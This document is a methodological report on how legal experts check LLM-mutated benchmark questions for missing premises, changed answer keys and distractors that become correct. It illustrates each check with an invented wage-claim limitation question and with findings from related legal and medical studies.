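# Expert validation of LLM-generated benchmark items: how lawyers check that a mutated question keeps its intent and answer

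## Mutated legal test questions and what they must preserve

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers give to different AI systems to compare their scores. Legal benchmark questions often come from exams. For example, MMLU, a widely used benchmark of 57 subjects, has sets on professional law, jurisprudence and international law, and LEXam draws on law school exams. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can rewrite such questions in bulk, and researchers increasingly use them to do so. In this report, an original question is the existing question with its answer, and a mutated question is a variant made by deliberately changing the original.

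A mutated question is useful only if its stated answer is right. Lawyers need to check the variants because one word or date can decide a case. No published study seems to have had lawyers check mutated legal multiple-choice questions for all the main defects at once. The evidence comes from related work, such as studies of criminal cases with one fact changed or tax problems with new numbers, and some of it is more relevant than the rest.

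### The parts of a legal question

The following question, with an invented statute, will serve as the example throughout.

> A statute requires an employee to file a wage claim within two years of the date the wages were due. An employee's wages were due on 1 March 2023. The employee filed the claim on 10 February 2025. Is the claim timely?
>
> - A. Timely, because the employee filed within two years.
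> - B. Late, because more than two years passed.
> - C. Late, because the employment had ended.
> - D. Timely, because wage claims have no deadline.

The answer is A. The two years ran out on 1 March 2025, and the employee filed nineteen days before that.

In this question, the answer key, which is the option the benchmark counts as correct, is A. The other three options are distractors, which the writer intends to be wrong. A premise is any fact or legal rule that a solver needs to reach the answer. This question has three: the two-year rule with its starting point, the due date and the filing date. The question's intent is the legal issue and the reasoning step that the writer set out to test. Here, the solver must apply a limitation period (a legal deadline for bringing a claim) by counting from the right date and comparing the result with the limit.

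Many exam questions leave out the rule and expect the solver to know it. The premises then include which jurisdiction's law applies, and as of what date. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that legal truth depends on jurisdiction and date in a way that medical truth mostly does not. A statute that applied in 2021 may no longer be in force. The wage-claim question avoids this difficulty by supplying its own rule.

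Lou and Shin (2026) observe in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that benchmark questions present the facts in a legally sensible order, with irrelevant details already removed. Anyone rewriting these questions should be careful with the remaining facts, since the answer depends on many of them.

Distractors need as much care as the correct option. When Molfetta and colleagues had a language model generate 1,127 questions on how EU laws repeal, correct or extend one another, they required the wrong options to be legally plausible and close in meaning to the right one, so that a solver could not find the answer just by ruling out the others. This is good test design, but it also means that a small edit could make some distractors true.

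### Why researchers rewrite old questions

Models learn from text that comes largely from the web, where popular benchmarks are also available. A model trained on a question may recall the answer without doing the reasoning, a problem researchers call contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8 percent, the results contained both much of the wording and the correct answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, gave models an MMLU question without its options, and some of the models produced the original options word for word.

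In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of contamination in law, using SARA, a benchmark of tax-law problems. They asked each model to pick out a problem's original wording from among close paraphrases, which a model that had never seen the benchmark should manage no more often than chance. After correcting for chance and for models' tendency to favour certain positions in a list, they estimated contamination at 24.5 to 29 percent for GPT-4o and 90.5 to 92 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. However, a model might recognise the original by its style, because a person wrote it and a language model wrote the paraphrases. Still, estimates this large make it hard to treat a high SARA score as a measure of tax reasoning alone.

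Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve the problem of contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that in fields such as law, the source material has to be public before anyone can write a question about it, so a model may have read the statute or the judgment even if the question never leaked. In a subtler case they describe, the question is new but follows a template so common that a model can answer from the pattern. To counter this, they recommend choosing in advance a set of changes that do not affect the ability being tested, such as renamed parties, altered numbers or clauses with no bearing on the answer, and reporting scores on the original and changed questions side by side.

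Researchers could write fresh questions instead, but expert time is expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written questions, cost more than $120,000, according to *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Mutation reuses work that experts have already done, but it doesn't guarantee novelty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which offers benchmark makers a checklist, recommends testing items for contamination, especially when a language model generated them. The mutated questions must be sound before anyone can ask whether mutation defeats memorisation.

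### What each kind of change promises

An answer-preserving mutation changes a question in a way that should leave the original answer correct. An answer-changing mutation should make a different answer correct, which the person making the change specifies in advance. If k(x) is the correct answer to question x and τ(x) is the mutated question, then an answer-preserving mutation should satisfy k(τ(x)) = k(x), and an answer-changing mutation should satisfy k(τ(x)) = k′, where k′ is the specified answer and k′ ≠ k(x).

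*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between label-preserving and label-changing edits in Chinese criminal law. One of its formulas counts any changed prediction as a success on a label-changing edit, but its experiments also compare the prediction with the updated list of statutes. Only the stricter test works for a multiple-choice question, because knowing that the answer is no longer A leaves three candidates, and the answer key has to name one.

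| Change | Applied to the wage-claim question | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Is the claim timely?" becomes "Did the employee file in time?" | Still A |
| Changed name | "An employee" becomes "Ana Ortega, an employee" | Still A |
| Added irrelevant fact | The employee worked on the third floor | Still A |
| Replaced option | D becomes "Timely: the deadline is five years" | Still A |
| Changed decisive fact | The filing date becomes 10 April 2025 | Now B |

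Most mutation methods in use are meant to preserve the answer. Sun and colleagues compiled twenty methods, some from the literature and some their own. Sixteen should keep the question's meaning, and the other four produce questions with a new meaning.

Even a small rewording can change what a legal question means. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, include typos and legal synonyms among the slips that legal experts tend to read past. But no lawyer would read past the edit in *LexFlip* (2026) that changes the French *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may"), which turns an obligation into a permission. The label on that edit rests on definition rather than lawyers' ratings, which seems reasonable for so clear a pair. Definition isn't enough for the many words whose legal weight depends on the field and the statute. Typos can also affect meaning. In an example that Lou and Shin print, random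 misspelling turned "do not apply" into "do nt apply". Most readers will recover the "not", but the answer depends on it.

Names can be changed safely as long as they carry no legal role. Chen and colleagues treat a defendant's gender, ethnicity and wealth as legally irrelevant, but treat the person's identity as material where an offence requires it, as when only a public official can commit it. The wage statute refers to an employee, so a variant that mentions only "Ana Ortega" leaves out the fact that she is one.

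Adding facts to a question doesn't change its answer if the facts really are irrelevant. Lou and Shin surrounded 100 LEXam questions with third-person descriptions of beautiful scenery that contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms. A lawyer hardly needs to check such text. More realistic additions are riskier. If the wage claimant had complained to the employer by letter in 2023, a careful reader might wonder whether the letter affected the deadline, and the fact would no longer be plainly irrelevant.

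Changing the options can change which letter or text is correct. Zhao and colleagues shuffle the options of a question on the name of the rule h\*x = x\*h, which moves "Commutativity rule" from A to C. The answer is still the same, so preserving it must mean preserving the content of the correct option and updating the key to match. In half of the cases, they then replace an option with "None of the other choices", which becomes the correct answer if the replaced option was correct. Molfetta and colleagues use a similar replacement, always on the correct option. This sets a strict requirement, because "none" is right only if every remaining distractor is wrong. A loosely worded distractor that did little harm beside a clearly better option can now spoil the question. Zhao and colleagues also say that this replacement alters the difficulty, whereas rephrasing and shuffling do not.

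The closest legal example of changing a decisive fact is CAIL-MC, a dataset that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) present in *PROSE*. It holds 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. One version in each pair supports the charge, while the other changes one legally decisive condition so that the charge fails, for example because the accused acted in self-defence or lacked an element of the offence. The task is a yes-or-no judgment on the charge rather than a choice among options, but the requirement on the changed version has the same form. The instructions that Wang and colleagues gave to the language model show how much law is involved in meeting that requirement. The danger that justifies an act must exist at the time of the act, since a later event cannot undo a completed offence. If the accused committed several acts, each sufficient for the charge, the change must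 cover them all.

Tax law is one of the few areas where human experts had already written a statute as computer logic, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues could automate part of this work. They used that logic to recompute the answer whenever they changed a case's numbers by up to 30 percent or altered the numbers in the statute. For paraphrased cases, they kept the original answer.

A changed rule does not always change the answer. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental enforcement, pairs one set of facts with an original and an altered legal provision and records the expected conclusion under each. If the alteration does not affect the case, the conclusion stays the same. In a multiple-choice question, the options may also need revision. If the wage statute's period is cut to one year, the claim is late, but option B now gives a false reason why.

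The name of a change is therefore a poor guide to what it is meant to preserve, especially when several edits are combined. Chen and colleagues list 65 test cases under "expression", which suggests that only the wording changed, but the correct legal label changed in 41.5 percent of them. This is probably because one case can combine several edits, as an example in their dataset does. Each mutated question needs its own statement of what it is meant to preserve.

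### Keeping the answer and keeping the intent

A mutated question can keep its answer and still test something else. Suppose a variant of the wage-claim question states that the employee filed within two years, adds that the employment had ended, and asks whether the claim is timely. The answer is still A, but the solver no longer has to count anything, and the issue is now whether the end of employment affects the deadline. Changing the filing date in the original question to 10 April 2025, however, makes the answer B while leaving the issue and the reasoning step the same. This is why Angulo and colleagues can list altered numbers among the changes that preserve what a question tests, and Chen and colleagues can list a changed amount among those that alter the outcome. A reviewer has to judge both what the question tests and whether its answer has changed.

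Sun and colleagues propose a measure, fidelity, that catches some shifts of intent. Take a model that has not seen the benchmark and give each question a 1 if the model answers it correctly and a 0 if it does not, first for the originals (x) and then for the mutated versions (y). With n questions,

Fidelity = 1 − (number of questions where xᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / n.

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets only the first two right in the original set and only the last two right in the mutated set. Its accuracy is 40 percent both times, but four of the five marks differ, so fidelity is 0.2 and the two sets probably do not measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues add that low fidelity does not prove the new questions are bad, but signals that the difficulty or the ability being tested may have changed and that a person may need to check. High fidelity does not prove that a mutated question tests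 the same issue as the original. A strong model would correctly answer both the original wage-claim question and the variant about ended employment, so the two would count as a perfect match despite testing different issues.

This distinction affects how to interpret a drop in scores. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions, about 17 of them from professional law, replacing key terms with indirect descriptions. Across six models, average accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5 to 43.7 percent. They take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording, which may be right. But some of the variants may also have become harder or lost their answer, because in law the technical term is often what is at issue, and a description can be vaguer than the term. Reddy M and Karmakar describe no expert check that could distinguish these explanations. Rewording can also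 make a question easier. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reports on legal scenarios rewritten in calm and in distressed everyday language, and in some cases the distressed version improved a model's performance because it added clarifying emphasis.

### A faithful rewording and three defects

Here is a variant of the wage-claim question that keeps both the answer and the intent. The options stay as they were.

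> On 10 February 2025, an employee filed a claim for wages that were due on 1 March 2023. By statute, an employee must file such a claim within two years of the date the wages were due. Did the employee file in time?

The mutated question puts the facts before the rule and rewords the closing question. It keeps all three premises, still requires the solver to count from the due date to the filing date, and adds no support for any distractor. It keeps "filed" instead of using the near-synonym "sent" because the deadline concerns filing, and an office may receive a claim some days after the employee sends it. Changing "within two years of" to "two years from" could conceivably matter to a claim on the last day, but it makes no difference here, with nineteen days to spare.

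Reviewers mainly look for three defects. The first is a missing premise, where the variant leaves out a fact or rule that the solver needs, such as the date the wages were due. The second is a changed answer, where a change makes a different option correct and nobody updates the key. The third is a distractor that becomes correct alongside the intended answer because the facts or options changed. An item is invalid if it has no correct answer, more than one correct answer, or a wrong key.

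## Checking that no needed fact or rule has gone missing

A question can lose a premise and still read naturally. This variant of the wage-claim question changes only the due date and keeps the same options.

> A statute requires an employee to file a wage claim within two years of the date the wages were due. An employee's wages were due in early 2023. The employee filed the claim on 10 February 2025. Is the claim timely?

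The employee filed three weeks late if the wages were due on 20 January 2023, but on time if they were due on 1 March 2023, as in the original. Both dates fall in early 2023, so the facts fit both option A and option B. No option covers the possibility that the answer depends on the exact date, so the item is invalid.

### The check in four steps

The reviewer starts by listing what the governing rule requires, and then looks for a stated fact to match each requirement. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, put these two steps into a formula for unemployment-benefit claims in Colorado. If R is the set of legal requirements and F is the set of facts in the question, the information gap is

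G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}.

A decision should follow only when G is empty. Read literally, the formula also counts requirements that the facts plainly defeat, such as a two-year deadline when the employee filed after three years, even though such a case is easy to decide. For checking test questions, it is better to count only requirements that the facts neither establish nor rule out.

| What the rule needs | What the variant states | Settled? |
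|---|---|---|
| A claimant who is an employee | "An employee" | Yes |
| A claim for wages | "Wages" | Yes |
| The date the wages were due | "Early 2023" | No |
| The date of filing | 10 February 2025 | Yes |

The third step is to ask whether the gap matters. The question has one answer only if every complete situation that fits the wording leads to the same correct answer. Here the answer is B for due dates before 10 February 2023 and A for later ones. If the variant gave the due date as "March 2023", the exact day would still be missing, but the question would be sound because every day in March leads to A. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to hospital incidents that may need reporting under Minnesota's rules. It creates cases with missing information by withholding facts until the rest is compatible with both verdicts.

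A detailed question can still lack a needed fact. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of consultations about Chinese civil cases, gives the example of a worker who reports the days worked each month and the exact sum owed, 4,380 yuan. The boss says that a foreman did the hiring, and the worker cannot remember what the agreement said. These facts don't establish who the employer was or, therefore, who owes the money. A reader may miss this gap among the figures, but a reviewer who has written "employer" on the list of requirements will find no fact to enter beside it.

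Legal training seems to help people remember the facts that matter. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues showed real cases to eight law students and eight students without legal training for two minutes each, then asked them to describe the cases from memory. The law students included 86.6 percent of the decisive details and the others 68.1 percent, in texts of similar length. A language model can refer to the original when it rewrites a question, so these figures don't apply directly, but they suggest that a reviewer without legal training would overlook some omissions.

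The reviewer also needs a rule for facts that the case leaves out. Afane and colleagues accept a stated fact as true, without proof, unless another stated fact contradicts it. They treat an unstated fact as unknown rather than false. In one of their cases, an employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. The official guidance requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it. The case does not mention an objection, so whether the worker objected is unknown, even if a reader might infer it from how soon the worker quit. Conflicting accounts from the worker and the employer on a decisive point also count as a gap.

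### Which law applies, and as of when

The fourth step is to confirm that the question specifies the jurisdiction and the relevant dates. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. Nobody can state the tenant's filing deadline without knowing the jurisdiction and the date the tenant gave notice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models, describes a test in which each legal query lacks one to six listed elements. One query, about a goat that has injured two farmhands, omits the state whose law applies and the owner of the goat. A rewrite could easily drop either detail. For example, a model told to change the setting might replace "a farm in Texas" with "a remote farm", which would leave the governing law unspecified.

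A question about a recently amended statute may need to specify more than one date. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Korean law, includes 100 questions about cases in which the law had changed. Two reference dates, such as the day the legislature promulgated an amendment and the day it took effect, divide time into three periods. The solver must choose which periods the unlawful act and the trial would have to fall in to reproduce the original outcome. If a legislature cut the wage-claim period from two years to one during 2024, the solver would also have to know whether the shorter period covers wages that were already due. Phrases such as "under current law" are particularly risky because a later change in the law may make the answer key wrong even if nobody edits the question.

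### What the solver can be expected to supply

Taken literally, the third step would reject every legal question, because someone can always imagine a further fact that changes the answer. For example, the employer might have agreed in writing to extend the deadline, or a court might have paused it while the employee was seriously ill. Exam writers usually rely on a convention that no exception applies unless something in the question raises it.

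This convention partly conflicts with the rule that silence proves nothing. Afane and colleagues handle a similar problem by stating their assumptions. Their fuller instructions tell the model to assume that a claimant is able and available for work and has earned enough to qualify, unless the question states otherwise. Those conditions apply across claims and are not what the questions test. A question must still state the facts needed for requirements specific to the dispute. Similarly, the wage claim has to include the due date because it is part of the basic rule, but it need not mention whether an extension was agreed, since that is an exception.

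There should be a similar limit on how much law a question can leave unstated. A reasonable test is whether competent lawyers would all supply the same rule. If they would supply different rules that lead to different answers, the question has to state the rule or name the jurisdiction.

A mutation can make a premise necessary that the original question didn't need. The original deadline, 1 March 2025, is a Saturday. Many legal systems extend a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day, but the employee filed in February, so the original answer doesn't depend on such a rule. Suppose a variant moves the filing date to Monday, 3 March. The claim is now timely only if a weekend rule applies, and the question doesn't say whether one does. A reviewer who only compared the two texts for deletions would miss this problem, because the mutation removed nothing.

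### Vague terms and deliberate ambiguity

An answer can be uncertain even when all the facts are given, because the rule is vague. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, in *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas*, distinguish facts that a case description omits from open-textured terms, whose limits are a matter of judgment. The pay-cut case has both problems. One more sentence could settle whether the worker objected. But lawyers might still disagree about whether the cut was "unreasonable" after learning all the relevant facts, including the employer's finances and whether other workers accepted the same cut.

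Han and colleagues' benchmark separates cases with missing information from "uncertain" cases, which give all the clinical facts but fall where the reporting policy is silent or contradicts itself. The right response to an uncertain case is to refer it to a person. Two patient-safety experts jointly reviewed 90 of the generated cases, 30 of each type. They agreed that the outcome was open in 29 of the 30 cases with missing information and that the policy was ambiguous in all 30 uncertain cases, and they accepted the stated verdict in 28 of the 30 complete cases. These results are encouraging for a method that generates cases from a structured list of conditions, though the sample is small and the field is hospital reporting rather than legal exams.

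An exam writer may leave a point open on purpose, for example to ask for the strongest argument on each side. The variant should then leave it open too. The reviewer can't always tell from the variant alone whether an ambiguity is deliberate, but the original question usually shows this, as does a written statement of what the mutation is meant to preserve. If the original facts clearly satisfied a vague standard and the new ones are borderline, the ambiguity is probably accidental.

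### Benchmarks that withhold facts on purpose

Some benchmarks leave out facts to see whether a model notices. Their makers have to show that a fact is absent and that the answer depends on it. A reviewer must establish the same two things before rejecting a mutated question for a missing fact.

Zhang and colleagues describe how experts checked the facts in LexPilot, a benchmark that draws on 432 Chinese civil judgments in which the court named the points in dispute. For each case, a language model extracted the facts that bear on those points and wrote two consultations, one with the facts and one without. Two experts with master's degrees in law corrected the extracted facts and then checked the consultations. They confirmed that the designated facts appeared nowhere in the incomplete version, then compared the remaining details with the court's reasoning to verify that the omission prevented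 a definite conclusion. If those details still supported the court's reasoning, the experts deleted them too. In the complete versions, they restored facts that the model had dropped.

The comparison with the court's reasoning is the most useful part of this procedure, because a fact can be absent without being needed. But it requires a judgment that sets out which facts decided the case, and a mutated exam question doesn't have one. The closest substitute is the explanation that some exams publish with their answers. Each expert covered 216 judgments in twelve hours, or only about three minutes and twenty seconds per judgment, including both consultations and a check for personal information. Only one expert checked each judgment, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

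SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark on Singapore law, relies more on its authors. Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority built it, as Sehwag (2026) describes in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*. Legal professionals qualified in Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions, 760 of which deliberately omit information that decides the answer. Each of the 760 also has a version with the missing facts, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. One example concerns the penalty for speeding on an expressway, which depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points. Experts also wrote the 12,546 criteria for grading the answers. Sehwag does not mention a second lawyer checking the finished questions, so the evidence that the right facts are missing is mainly the authors' expertise.

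The clarifying questions that models asked on SG-LegalClarify could help with this check. Without web search, the models asked none in about 39 percent of the scenarios with missing facts, and asked some in about 28 percent of the scenarios meant to have enough information. Most of those questions were probably unnecessary, but a few may point to a fact that the scenario's author took for granted, so a lawyer could review them.

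CALRK-Bench tests for missing law instead of missing facts. Jung and colleagues made 279 questions from 22 consultations from a Korean legal aid service. Each question supplies all, some or none of the statutory provisions that the consultation requires, and the solver must pick the missing provision or answer that none is missing. The wrong options are provisions that courts have cited alongside the right one but that would lead to a different conclusion. GPT-5 and Gemini Flash did worst when only some of the necessary provisions were present. With a low reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 97.3 percent when the law was complete, 75.6 percent when all the necessary provisions were missing and 65.1 percent when only some were. Human reviewers may also find partial omissions harder, since a question with most of its law in place looks complete. A law professor reviewed the task definitions and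 the way the options were constructed, and a practitioner advised on them. This review of the design offers less assurance about any single question than an item-by-item review would.

The closest match to mutation is *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), which has 58 base queries and 144 variants that each lack something material. They cover 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them. Models had to name what was missing, and none scored above 0.46 on a measure called F2. If P is the share of flagged facts that really are missing and R is the share of missing facts that the model flags, then

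F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The formula gives more weight to R, so it penalizes an overlooked gap more than a false alarm. This priority also makes sense for a reviewer, because an overlooked gap leaves an invalid item in the benchmark, while a false alarm usually requires only a second look.

Checking for missing facts can still produce too many false alarms. Afane and colleagues tested models on 250 questions, 56 percent of which lacked critical facts. With a standard prompt, GPT 5.2 correctly withheld a decision in 30 percent of the incomplete cases. With detailed instructions to watch for missing information, it did so in 90 percent, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent. Lawyers who are told to look for gaps might likewise report them in complete questions. One safeguard is to require anyone who reports a missing premise to name the fact and give two plausible versions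 of it that lead to different answers. For the "early 2023" variant, the dates 20 January and 1 March meet this requirement.

Afane and colleagues made their incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones, and they note that real gaps are messier because facts can be ambiguous or their relevance disputed. Rewriting by a language model may well produce more of these messier gaps. For example, if a variant gives a due date only as "early 2023", a reviewer who only checks whether there is a due date would accept it.

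### Gaps that were there before the mutation

Some questions are defective before anyone rewrites them. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, examined KMMLU, a Korean benchmark of exam questions collected from websites. They defined four types of error: leaked answers, unclear wording, notation errors and ill-posed questions. The last type is the closest to a missing premise. GPT-4o labelled the whole test set and found at least one of these errors in 7.66 percent of the questions. By this count, which depends on the model's judgment, at most 7.66 percent are ill-posed. Hong and colleagues then reviewed a narrower selection by hand to produce KMMLU-Redux, a cleaned set of 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams.

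These are not law exams, so the figure doesn't reliably show how often legal questions lack a premise. It is still a reason to run the four steps on the original question whenever a variant fails them. If the original has the same gap, every other variant probably has it too, and a better mutation method will not remove it.

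## Checking the correct answer and the wrong options

A question can contain every fact and rule it needs and still have the wrong answer key or two correct options. The reviewer has to solve the mutated question from scratch, compare the result with the key, and examine each distractor.

### When a changed fact changes the answer

A changed fact is legally material if it can affect the outcome under the governing rule. It can do so only by changing whether the case meets one of the rule's elements, the conditions the rule sets. In the wage-claim question, the relevant element is filing within two years, which makes the deadline 1 March 2025. If a mutation moves the filing date from 10 to 28 February, the claim is still in time and A remains correct. If it moves the date to 10 April, the claim is forty days late and B becomes correct.

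Chen and colleagues express this idea in formal logic for Chinese criminal law. In simplified form, a clause of a statute applies when

(the case has the required elements) ∧ (it reaches any threshold) ∧ (no exception applies),

where ∧ means "and". One of their examples is a man who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. As they encode the law, selling less than 10 grams without serious circumstances carries at most three years in prison, while selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. A variant with 6 grams would keep the sentencing range, and one with 12 grams would not. The price does not appear among the conditions, so a mutation could change it freely.

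Their taxonomy sorts changes by the part of the legal reasoning they affect. The wage-claim examples in this table are new.

| Type of change | Should the outcome change? | Wage-claim example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or procedural detail | No | The claimant is wealthy |
| Wording of the facts | No | The facts come before the rule |
| Rule that does not apply | No | The question also quotes a one-year limit for tax refunds |
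| Immaterial fact | No | The wages were for night shifts |
| Pressure on the conclusion | No | A colleague insists that the claim is late |
| Element of the rule | Yes | The employee files on 10 April 2025 |
| Mental state | Yes | None, because this deadline does not depend on intent |
| Exception or special condition | Yes | The statute gives seasonal workers only one year, and the claimant is one |
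| Boundary between similar rules | Yes | The employer owes the money as a loan, not as wages |

Some material changes leave no correct option. The seasonal worker's claim is late, but not for the reason in option B, and the wage statute does not cover the loan. In both cases, someone has to rewrite the options too.

The taxonomy can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still has to apply the rule. In a breakdown of 296 of Chen and colleagues' test cases, 18 had an edit to an amount, and the applicable statutes changed in only half of those. In the other half, the new amount probably often stayed on the same side of the threshold. The statutes changed in 12 of the 13 cases with an edit to the harm caused. These groups are small, and one case can combine several edits. In one bribery case, the edits add an intermediary, a benefit and the suspect's surrender to the authorities,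 but the only recorded effect is that Article 67, the provision on surrender, now applies. The other two edits apparently didn't affect the list of statutes, though a reviewer who saw only the label "changed" might assume that all three did.

Besides that label, each of the dataset's 8,000 pairs lists the applicable statutes before and after the change, with an explanation of the effect. A similar note on each mutated question would let a lawyer check a specific legal claim, for example "the filing date moves past 1 March 2025, so the answer changes from A to B". The researchers generated the cases from templates, so a mistake about the law in one template could recur in many of the cases.

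Whether a change is material also depends on which law the question is about. Molfetta and colleagues give the example of a question on the rules for catching saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new European regulation had replaced the earlier rules for saithe but not for herring. To test whether models would follow misleading material, the researchers altered the regulation's text so that it seemed to cover both fish, and kept the original answer key. Keeping the key was legitimate because the question concerned the law actually in force and the instructions warned that the supplied text might be misleading. The same kind of edit would change the answer to a question that supplies its own statute, like the wage-claim question.

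### Changes that miss their target

A mutation meant to change the correct answer can fail to change it. The closest available count of such failures comes from medicine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model had to find the smallest realistic change that would make a specified different option correct, rewrite the question, and answer the new version. Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3 percent) counted as valid. The study sorted the other 672 into four classes, shown here with equivalents for a wage-claim variant whose new answer should be B.

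| Class | Failures | What went wrong | Wage-claim equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 385 (57.3%) | The answer did not change | The filing date moves only to 28 February 2025 |
| Too dramatic | 175 (26.0%) | The edit changed more than it needed to | The dates, the statute and the type of claim all change |
| Circular | 104 (15.5%) | The text asserted the new answer without changing the facts | "The claim was late" appears beside the original dates |
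| Format failure | 8 (1.2%) | Software could not read the output | The new question has no options |

In one successful attempt to change a question's answer, the model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms. The question asked for the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and gave a formula based on body weight. The dose rose from 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units to 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000 units, which was the target option. In a failed attempt, the model changed a 24-year-old man with a bowel disease to a woman of the same age, and the answer stayed the same. An automated judge scored the realism of each change out of five, giving the failed change a 5 and the successful one a 4. A lawyer should judge separately whether a new fact is believable and whether it changes the outcome.

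Each class would affect a legal benchmark differently. A same-direction failure makes the answer key wrong, because the key lists B when the correct answer is still A. An overly dramatic change may have the right key but test a different legal issue from the original. A circular change can make the question contradict itself, so a solver who counts the days chooses A and one who trusts the narrator chooses B.

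The 25.3 percent figure is less informative than the classes. No clinician checked the results, and each model judged the effect of its own edit by answering the new question, so a sound edit would count as a failure if the model missed its effect. Some of the models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would probably do better. Still, the results suggest that a model that answers questions well may not change them well. One model answered 81.6 percent of the original questions correctly but made valid changes only 10 percent of the time. The highest rate of valid changes for any model was 63.3 percent.

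The choice of target may also have contributed to the failures. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used the first option that differed from the model's original answer, whether or not a small change to the facts could make it correct. In the wage-claim question, a new filing date can make B correct but not C or D, which misstate the law and would be correct only if the statute changed. Whoever plans the mutation should choose an option that a change to the facts can make correct.

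### Testing each option on its own

A reviewer has to decide whether each option is true on its own, even after finding a clearly correct one, at which point someone taking the exam could stop. In law, an option often combines a conclusion with a reason. For the option to be correct, both have to be right and the reason has to support the conclusion.

Suppose a mutation keeps the facts of the wage-claim question but replaces option D, "Timely, because wage claims have no deadline", with "Timely, because fewer than 24 months passed".

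| Option | Conclusion | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Timely, because the employee filed within two years | Right | Right | Correct |
| B. Late, because more than two years passed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| C. Late, because the employment had ended | Wrong | Irrelevant under the statute | Wrong |
| D. Timely, because fewer than 24 months passed | Right | Right | Correct |

The employee filed 23 months and 9 days after the wages were due. Two years are 24 months, so D is right for the same reason as A. A solver who chooses D has understood the rule but gets no credit. A reviewer who checks only the key will miss this defect because A is still correct.

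The full check amounts to a count. Let c(o) be 1 if option o is correct when read alone, and 0 if it is not. A sound question with one answer needs

c(key) = 1 and c(A) + c(B) + c(C) + c(D) = 1.

With the new option D, the sum is 2. Software can flag some questions like this, but it may take a lawyer to decide whether two legal reasons are equivalent.

Some options are harder to classify. "Timely, because the employee filed before April 2025" has the right conclusion and a true fact, but the fact does not justify the conclusion. A claim filed on 10 March would also be before April, yet it would be late. A strict reviewer would call the option wrong, but a solver might reasonably object, so it would be better to replace it.

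Answer-changing mutations need particular care because they can make a distractor's conclusion correct. Changing the filing date to 10 April 2025 makes the claim late, so option C is wrong only in the reason it gives. If another edit adds that the employee had left the job and that the statute bars claims by former employees, the claim fails on two grounds, and a question that asks for the reason has two correct answers, B and C.

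Real legal distractors often share part of their content with the correct option. In the fishing question, the correct option is that the new regulation governs saithe and an older one still governs herring. One distractor is that the new regulation governs both, so half of it is true. If a mutation extended the new regulation to herring, that distractor would become the correct answer.

Another risk is that a distractor naming a similar offence or provision actually applies to the facts. Chen and colleagues grouped Chinese criminal provisions that are easy to confuse, such as those on theft and fraud, and asked models to pick the ones that applied to a case. When at least one provision in the group applied, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the applicable ones in 58.57 percent of cases. It missed an applicable provision in 39.39 percent and chose an inapplicable one in only 6.39 percent. Writing distractors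 is a different task, but a model that tends to overlook applicable provisions could easily offer one as a wrong answer. The reviewer should look up every provision that a distractor names, even if the keyed option is clearly correct.

Exams sometimes ask for the best answer instead of the only correct one, so a distractor can be partly right. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, consider this format too rigid for subjective questions. They cite research on commonsense questions in which people rated a distractor the most plausible option more than 20 percent of the time. In one question about how someone feels after retaking a failed test, the keyed answer is "accomplished", but the options also include "relieved" and "proud". Legal standards such as "reasonable" can create the same problem. For a best-answer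 question, the reviewer should be able to give a legal reason why the keyed option is better than each of the others. The reviewer could not give such a reason for choosing between "within two years" and "fewer than 24 months".

Balepur and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers adopt educators' item-writing rules, including the rule that distractors must be wrong. Picking the best answer doesn't show that the other options are wrong. Molfetta and colleagues had three language models audit 100 of their generated questions on EU law. Each model picked the single best answer, judged whether the law supported the answer key, and judged whether the distractors were plausible misreadings. The models did not check whether any distractor was also correct, and a correct distractor will usually seem very plausible.

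### Formats that need every distractor to be wrong

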